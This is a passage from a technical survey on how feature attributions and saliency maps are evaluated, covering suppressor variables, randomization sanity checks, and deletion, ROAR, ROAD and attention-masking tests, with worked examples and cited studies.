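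The known evidence was the pixels in the two class blobs. The first measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random evidence pixel scores higher than a random non-evidence pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second measure is the share of evidence pixels among those scoring above a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the non-evidence pixels. It largely ignores evidence pixels with low scores, because a model need not use all the available evidence.

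When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost always right. The linear activation pattern and FIRM scored close to perfect on both measures, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern idea to neural networks. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a network's output backward through its layers, did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an area of around 0.6. In an example dataset, permutation importance and LRP scored the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, much higher than the lower left, which contained only signal.

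PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well, but they produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. Since the evidence was in the same place every time, a method could do well without explaining individual images.

Later tests varied the location of the evidence and used non-linear tasks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses an example with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The features are $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The slope of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is almost never zero.

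Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a local linear function, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with that function's output among training examples near the input. In the three-feature problem, this gives the suppressor a score of zero. On images of Tetris-like shapes, it clearly beat the other attribution methods in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated over a correlated background, simple edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known evidence, which users of real data don't have. On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's maps match the lesions better than LIME's in the examples they show. They advise treating even these maps as "suggestive rather than definitive".

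One can also try to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five such transformations to the same family of images and tested 16 attribution methods. Correlated backgrounds lowered the share of top-scored pixels that were evidence. Three transformations brought the average almost back to the level for uncorrelated noise, but the gains differed between methods. In the two-feature problem, the only transformation that removed the suppressor's weight was one of the least effective on images. The model also has to be trained on the transformed data, so this approach can't explain a model already in use.

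With photographs, a high score may provide little information about the data or the training. *Feature salience* trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and in another it appeared on half of each. The network trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Yet for five attribution methods, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in its relative score. Its presence in the test image explained 45% to 67%, in an analysis that included networks trained without watermarks. Some of those scores may be faithful, because an unfamiliar watermark can affect a network's output, but they are not evidence that the watermark is related to the class.

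### True to the model or true to the data

One objection to counting suppressor scores as errors is that the model $x_1-x_2$ uses $x_2$, and shuffling that column makes its predictions worse, so a faithful explanation should report it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence can be worth knowing, for example in debugging. But they argue that $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary together in the data, so changing one alone creates inputs from which we learn little about how the model normally behaves. Haufe and colleagues even describe an equivalent model as invariant to the suppressor.

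If the patient gets older, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. If a clerk mistypes the patient's age, only $x_2$ changes, and the output is wrong by the full size of the error. A score of −3 therefore describes the model's formula correctly, but age is unrelated to the disease, which a score of zero would reflect.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which gave the two aims their names. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The version that fills in values from other records gave body mass index a score of zero. The conditional version gave it some importance because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

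Each version was better at one task. Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' highest-scored features to average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much more when the scores came from the first version. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional version ranked more of those 40 near the top. The model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional version also gave credit to the others. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which version to recommend.

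To be true to the data, a method must therefore credit informative features that the model ignores and give no credit to uninformative features that the model uses. Conditional SHAP meets the first requirement but fails the second, as the score of 0.29 shows.

A doctor can misread either kind of explanation. If age has a high score because the model uses it, the doctor may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant may instead distrust a good model and reject it. If age has a score of zero because it is unrelated to the disease, the doctor may assume that the model ignores it and enter an average age for everyone. With the numbers used earlier, that would reduce accuracy from 95% to 84%.

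The first kind of error can misdirect a scientist's research. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. If an explanation highlights both regions, a scientist may assume that both are related to epilepsy and go on to study healthy tissue. An explanation true to the data avoids this error, but the scientist might then wrongly assume that the model uses every feature with a high score, as with body mass index.

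The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to sex to remove differences between the sexes that are unrelated to job performance. If $x_1$ is a test result with such a difference and $x_2$ encodes sex, the output $x_1-x_2$ doesn't depend on sex. If an auditor saw the weight on $x_2$ and had the feature removed, the model would rely on $x_1$ alone, and its output would differ between the sexes.

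### Defining the problem before the method

Haufe and colleagues think such confusion arises because researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. Importance then means whatever the algorithm computes, so nobody can say when its output is wrong. They propose that researchers first state what a particular user needs to know as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on known evidence, and improve qualities such as robustness.

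Haufe and colleagues' main example of a formal requirement is the statistical association property: a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. This requirement is too strict for some diagnostic questions. For example, a developer who wants to delete unused columns has to know about suppressors, and they themselves say that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators.

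The property is also hard to apply when features are informative only in combination. In the three-feature problem of Gjølbye and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the class too, because the class depends only on whether the two signals agree. Taken literally, the property would rule out a score for any of the three features. Separating the informative pair from the suppressor requires considering features jointly or knowing how the data were generated.

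For simpler data, Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only features that have both a high score and a measurable association with the outcome. In the first example, that leaves $x_1$. An analyst can also report the two results side by side, so that a feature with a high score and no association stands out as a possible suppressor. How often this matters in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. Wilming and colleagues recommend running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

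## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Some saliency maps depend very little on what the model has learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, can trace the outline of a bird without any model, so a saliency map that traces the same outline does not by itself show that the network recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomization tests to detect such maps. Both destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes. Researchers have since used the tests to accept or reject saliency methods, although later work shows that the results are harder to interpret than they first seemed.

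### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network's saliency map for one image. The researchers replace the weights in the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. In a variant, they randomize a single layer and leave the rest as trained, to see which layers the map depends on.

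The label test compares the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A large network can memorise even meaningless labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. If shuffling the diagnoses of CT scans before training left a map unchanged, the map could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

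Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels by score and correlated the ranks, once using signed scores and once using absolute values. For photographs, they added two measures of image similarity. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps. All these measures equal 1 for identical maps, and their averages were within 0.005 of zero when saliency maps were compared with random noise.

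### Which maps changed

The clearest failure was Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes backward through a ReLU.

| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes substantially | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected areas |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients | signs change, but the object's outline remains | signs change, but the outline remains |
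| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues overstated their result when they reported that Guided Backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a programming error had kept the maps identical once randomization reached the early layers. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when they randomized the output layer. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests, since its SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's.

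For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

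For example, suppose an image has 80 black pixels with value 0 and 20 white pixels with value 1, and two networks have unrelated random gradients. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero in both maps, so the maps look almost the same to the eye. If pixels are ranked by absolute score, the black pixels share the lowest ranks in both maps, and the expected rank correlation is 0.98. If they are ranked by signed score, each white pixel falls above or below the black pixels at random, and the expected correlation is zero.

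### Why Guided Backpropagation looks sharp

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately redraws the input image when the network is random and has enough filters. A filter is a small pattern of weights that a convolutional network compares with every patch of the image. Let $y$ be one patch, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_i$ the weight from that filter's output to the class score. In a network with one layer of filters, the patch's part of the map is proportional to

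$$\sum_i \max(V_i,0)\;w_i\;\mathbf{1}[\,w_i\cdot y>0\,]$$

The last factor keeps only the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it slightly, so their average points in the direction of $y$. The factors $\max(V_i,0)$ are never negative, so the filters add up instead of cancelling, and the sum approaches a multiple of the patch. Together, the patches reproduce the image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The plain gradient has $V_i$ in place of $\max(V_i,0)$. Since random weights are negative as often as positive, the filters cancel and leave noise.

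The filters' small size also matters. Nie and colleagues estimate that recovering 3 by 3 colour patches with an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of a thousand filters. In a random network without small filters, where every unit sees the whole image, 4,096 units were not enough and the map was noise.

In a trained network the filters respond mainly to edges and similar patterns, so smooth background drops out and the map looks even cleaner. Nie and colleagues examined VGG-16, a convolutional network with three fully connected layers at the top. When they traced different units in the first of these layers back to the image, they got nearly the same map. The layers above can only add these maps together with non-negative weights, which changes the brightness of the result but hardly its pattern. Randomizing the top layers therefore made almost no difference, while randomizing the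 first convolutional layer blurred the map. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several versions of LRP. These versions pass only positive scores backward, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices brings almost any starting scores to nearly the same proportions. For example, suppose each layer replaces each of two scores with two-thirds of itself plus one-third of the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with the scores (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" with (0, 1). After five layers, the scores are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502).

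On 200 ImageNet photographs, methods that ignore the model's later layers produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with a structural similarity (SSIM) close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. PatternAttribution also ignored the later layers, although it did well in the tests by Wilming, Budding and colleagues.

### Objects, words and other kinds of data

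A trained network and a random one may also produce similar maps because the correct map is similar for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network also responds to it, so similar maps do not necessarily mean that the method is flawed.

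Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, so they knew which object each network had to use. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps differed visibly from that of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Their result is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, because Guided Backpropagation does depend on a network's early layers, and these could differ between the networks Yona and Greenfeld compared.

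Results also differ between images and text. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients on Inception and on BERT, a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. For images, the maps still showed the structure of the picture after randomization. Without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, SSIM fell to almost half and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer on. For text, the maps became unrelated to the originals with or without the multiplication. The researchers added up the scores over the long list of numbers that represents each word, so positive and negative scores probably cancelled.

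This comparison used only ten images and ten texts, and the main measure was SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Using different measures may explain part of the difference in results, because the rank correlation between image maps also fell to about zero when the last layer was random.

Both tests can be adapted to time series and tables, but the image results may not transfer. A model made of decision trees has no layers to randomize from the top down, though an analyst can still retrain it on shuffled labels. The calculation with black and white pixels suggests that, on an electrocardiogram, any score that multiplies by the input will tend to follow the tall peaks, even with random weights. In a table with columns centred at zero, unusual values will tend to get large scores for the same reason. It makes sense to keep the signs of the scores in these tests, and to repeat the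 tests without the multiplication.

### Noise and surviving structure

A more basic criticism is of using the weight test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran the test on three ImageNet networks and compared its ranking with that of a deletion test. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the weight test, but clearly better in the deletion test, as did several versions of LRP. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion tests also have problems, so the conflict alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong. But they also gave two reasons to distrust the weight test's ranking.

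One is that noise improves a method's result. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with the same average score, SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the scores, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Scores drawn at random have a covariance of zero, so a method that outputs fresh random numbers every time gets a nearly perfect result. Now take an edge detector whose output has variance 1 and add random noise with variance 3 each time. The similarity drops from 1 to about 0.25, although the map still contains nothing from the model. Rank correlation and squared distance have the same weakness. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain their good results.

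The other reason is that randomizing from the output downward leaves part of the network intact. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the output respond to it, so an accurate map leaves the lake dark before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of inputs to a random unit is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group will outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals after the researchers randomized a late layer, and the LRP map barely changed, as an accurate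 map should.

Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repaired tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the order of randomization matters. Randomizing a single layer at either the top or the bottom of an ImageNet network reduced its accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. But the maps changed faster when randomization started at the bottom. With that order, the methods also differed less from one another, and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization, responded more clearly.

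Their first repair, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the maps. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse than before. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explained a small part of the gap.

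Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting distribution, $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat e$ for the map after complete randomization, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A faithful map should become less orderly when the network does, so a higher value is better. A method that always outputs the same kind of noise gets a value near zero. In this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method was consistently best. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test but still beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings, by small margins. Entropy also doesn't depend on location, so it would stay the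 same if all the bright pixels moved to the wrong side of the image.

Hedström and colleagues scored the tests themselves for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A test scores high if its results stay stable after slight changes to the images or the network but change after severe ones. Over 16 combinations of networks, datasets and groups of methods, the original test averaged 0.61, and the two repaired versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, averaged 0.62 and 0.65. Each repaired version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 combinations, often by less than the variation between runs. The improvements are modest, and none of the three tests is reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

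### What a pass and a fail show

Failing the randomization test counts against using a map to answer questions about the model, provided that the randomization changed the network's behaviour and that a correct map would have changed too. A map that stays the same when the output layer is randomized cannot explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", and developers should not use it to look for errors in what the network has learned. It may still help locate visible patterns. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

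Passing a randomization test shows only that the map depends on what the researchers randomized. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat, so the test excluded none of the methods when treated as yes-or-no. An edge detector with added noise could pass if the researchers measured only the similarity between maps. The plain gradient passes because it depends on the weights, but it can still assign zero to a feature that determines the output, or a large score to a suppressor variable.

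## Can removing features show whether an explanation is faithful?

Removing features can show whether an explanation ranks them better than chance, but the result can depend on what replaces them. If a saliency map marks the pixels a prediction depends on, removing those pixels should change the prediction more than removing others. Deletion tests check this. Different versions often rank the same explanations differently, sometimes because a test is flawed and sometimes because the tests measure different aspects of the model's behaviour.

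### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most common version of the removal test, along with an attribution method of the same name. The method makes many copies of an image, covers random parts of each, and scores each pixel by the model's average class score on the copies where that pixel is visible.

To test a saliency map, researchers sort the pixels from highest score to lowest and set them to a constant colour in batches, in that order. After each batch, they record the probability the network assigns to the class it originally predicted. Plotting this probability against the fraction of pixels removed gives the deletion curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

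The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest scores first. A larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because the network can classify an oval region restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon. They did not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

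The area also depends on the model and the image, so it means little without a comparison, usually with removal in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found on 30 time series that removing features in attribution order changed the forecast much faster than removing them in random order. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that attribution rankings beat random ones for 91% of predictions under deletion and 78% under insertion. These results correlated only weakly with how closely the scores satisfied completeness (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). Beating random order is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a ranking can do so and still miss most of the important features.

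### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses how three other common tests differ. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts, and $\phi$ the list of attribution scores. Let $R$ be the features that an explanation selects, for example the five with the highest attribution scores. Then $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with them removed.

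$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the resulting drop in the model's score with $\phi\cdot I$, the drop that the attribution scores $\phi$ predict. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. Lower values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, while higher values are better for comprehensiveness.

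A small example shows how these tests can conflict. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle by its front wheel $x_1$, back wheel $x_2$ and handlebars $x_3$, where 1 means visible and 0 means removed:

$$s(x)=0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3$$

The model's score is the same whether one wheel or both are visible. A photograph that shows both wheels and the handlebars scores 1. Explanation A comes from revealing the front wheel, the rear wheel and the handlebars in that order and crediting each with the rise in score it causes, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.4). Explanation B comes from removing each part on its own and recording the drop in score, which gives (0, 0, 0.4). The top feature is the front wheel for A and the handlebars for B.

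| Test | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the top feature (low is good) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | A |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature (high is good) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | B |
| Area under the insertion curve (high is good) | 0.70 | 0.63 | A |
| Area under the deletion curve (low is good) | 0.70 | 0.57 | B |
| Infidelity, removing one part at a time (low is good) | 0.12 | 0 | B |
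| Infidelity, removing all parts at once (low is good) | 0 | 0.36 | A |

The front wheel alone preserves more of the score than the handlebars alone, so A scores better on sufficiency. But removing the front wheel does not change the score while the back wheel is still there, so B scores better on comprehensiveness. Infidelity can favor either explanation, depending on which changes $I$ the researcher chooses. All six results are calculated correctly.

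Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the tests infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in strictly opposite orders for some model and input. They call such tests rank-non-equivalent. Their proof uses one model with four features and three explanations, each ranked best by a different test. As in the bicycle example, removing a feature never raises the model's score, so the tests can conflict even when the model behaves normally.

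### What replaces a removed feature

Removing a part in the bicycle example only means putting a zero in the formula, but a removed pixel in a photograph has to get some other colour, which may create an off-distribution input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of this on a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

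A researcher could also change which attribution methods score best by choosing a different replacement for the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods and found that the ranking changed substantially with the replacement. They proved that this happens even for linear models. If removal means setting a feature to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input ranks the features best, and Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE do equally well. If removal means adding random noise, the feature's value no longer matters, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best.

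Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not consider them more reliable. Insertion starts from an image with no original content, and 80% of its score comes from strongly off-distribution images. This favours maps that quickly make the image recognisable again, whatever the replacement. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) similarly prefers deletion because it begins close to the image that the map explains. It adds that spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion also tended to favour broader maps for networks that outline objects.

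The values that replace removed features can themselves be evidence for a class. Picard and colleagues gave networks images containing only the replacement, and the networks confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements tested. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimised maps directly for the insertion curve, likewise reports that entirely black inputs can produce high confidence.

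An ideal replacement would remove all the information in a region and still leave a familiar-looking image. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. The researchers propose generating a replacement for each network by optimising an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improved the trade-off, but it makes networks harder to compare because each is tested with a different replacement.

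### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Since the new network has seen altered images in training, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. An attribution method is better if accuracy falls faster as more pixels are removed.

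On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal at every removal level from 10% to 90%. They did no better than an edge detector. Two methods that combine gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better than random removal. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

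The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a map on a different model from the one the map explains. If we remove the front wheel from every bicycle photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to use the back wheel, so its accuracy stays high whether or not the original network used the front wheel. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They recommend removing several different fractions of the features, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

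A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows how much ROAR depends on the data. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried the signal, and removed them in the worst possible order, uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones. They regard the second result as correct. But all 16 features shared a common disturbance, so a linear model would use the 12 uninformative ones as suppressor variables, to cancel that disturbance in the other four. Removing them therefore damages the original model. The test without retraining correctly showed which features that model needed, while ROAR correctly showed which ones carry the signal.

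Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which an object is on either the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole there, and the retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly. To measure this effect, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showing it only which pixels a method had selected and none of their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

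Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also favours compact shapes, for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed a random half of the pixels, but 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice used the model. They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods, which makes the selected regions more compact but cannot add information about the model. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the blurred map got a better ROAR result than the original.

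Song and colleagues also prove that a map that contains no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than one that does. In their example, the outcome equals the first of two features and the second is irrelevant. An explanation that always marks the first feature gets a better result than one that correctly marks whichever feature a given model uses. This is because removing the first feature always removes the information needed to predict the outcome, even when the model being explained doesn't use that feature.

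### Filling the gap from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (remove and debias), which disguises the removed pixels instead of retraining the network. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves their equations together. It also adds a little random noise to keep the network from detecting the smooth filling.

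They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in two tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important first. A method that ranks pixels faithfully should do well in both. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, the methods' rankings in the two tests were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also stopped making much difference, since the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or higher. ROAD can therefore skip retraining, which cut the computing time for one method from over an hour to 33 seconds.

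A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than at finding important ones. ROAD also remains biased towards compact shapes, since blurring improved its result in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. This is probably because a single missing pixel can be estimated well from the average of its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels takes away little information. ROAD also requires features with meaningful neighbours, which the columns of a loan table do not have.

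### Leaving patches out of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, allow more direct removal. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others, a step called attention. Attention masking sets the weights of the removed patches to zero, so they play no part in the calculation and no colour has to replace them.

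Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three ordinary replacements. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and they tested seven saliency methods on 116 cases. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random order and for the best class-specific method.

| Replacement | Random order | Best method |
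|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 (Gradient Attention Rollout) |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 (Grad-CAM) |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 (Grad-CAM) |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 (both) |

When patches of the scans were blacked out, even the best method was barely distinguishable from removing patches in random order, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The same maps of the same scans were clearly better than random when the patches were removed by attention masking instead, so whether the methods looked better than chance depended only on how the patches were removed.

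Changing the replacement hardly affected the results for the best methods but greatly changed those for random order. With black patches, the area for random order was close to one third, which is what a network would get by always dividing its confidence equally among the three classes. Apparently a few black patches anywhere were enough to ruin the prediction, so their order hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar intensities, since their "black" was far darker than anything in the scans. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their "white" was equally extreme in the other direction and still left a visible gap.

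Poolpol and colleagues call attention masking the most principled of the four, but it works only for transformers, and a model trained only on complete scans may react oddly to missing patches too. The study covers one task and one network, whose accuracy was only 57%. Part of the best methods' advantage came from knowing which class to explain. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the area for a random order.

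Other models that process an image as a sequence of patches can similarly run without the removed patches. *READ* (2026) tests saliency maps for video models both by replacing removed regions with the average of the clip and by dropping them, which shortens the sequence the model processes.

### How consistent are the tests?

A test that ranks methods well on average may still say little about a single map. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with statistics that psychologists use to assess questionnaires. They applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and treated each of the 10,000 test images as a judge who ranks the five. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the judges agree:

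$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The value is 1 if the rankings are identical for every image and 0 if they are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it was 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. The method that wins on average is therefore often not the best one for the next image, which is a problem for a doctor judging the map of a single scan.

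The order of removal also affected the rankings. Gradient times input ranked best when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour. It ranked worst when the least important pixels were removed first, and the edge detector was among the best in that test. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information that the network uses. The edge detector did badly in the first test partly because repainting the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast without removing the edge.

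Tomsett and colleagues also compared deletion with a test that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score. If both tests measured faithfulness, maps that did well in one should do well in the other. The correlation between the two tests' scores ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The figures come from one small network, and the researchers offer them as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate. ROAD's rankings are more consistent, but they are averages over a whole dataset, so they do not contradict these results.

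### Choosing a test

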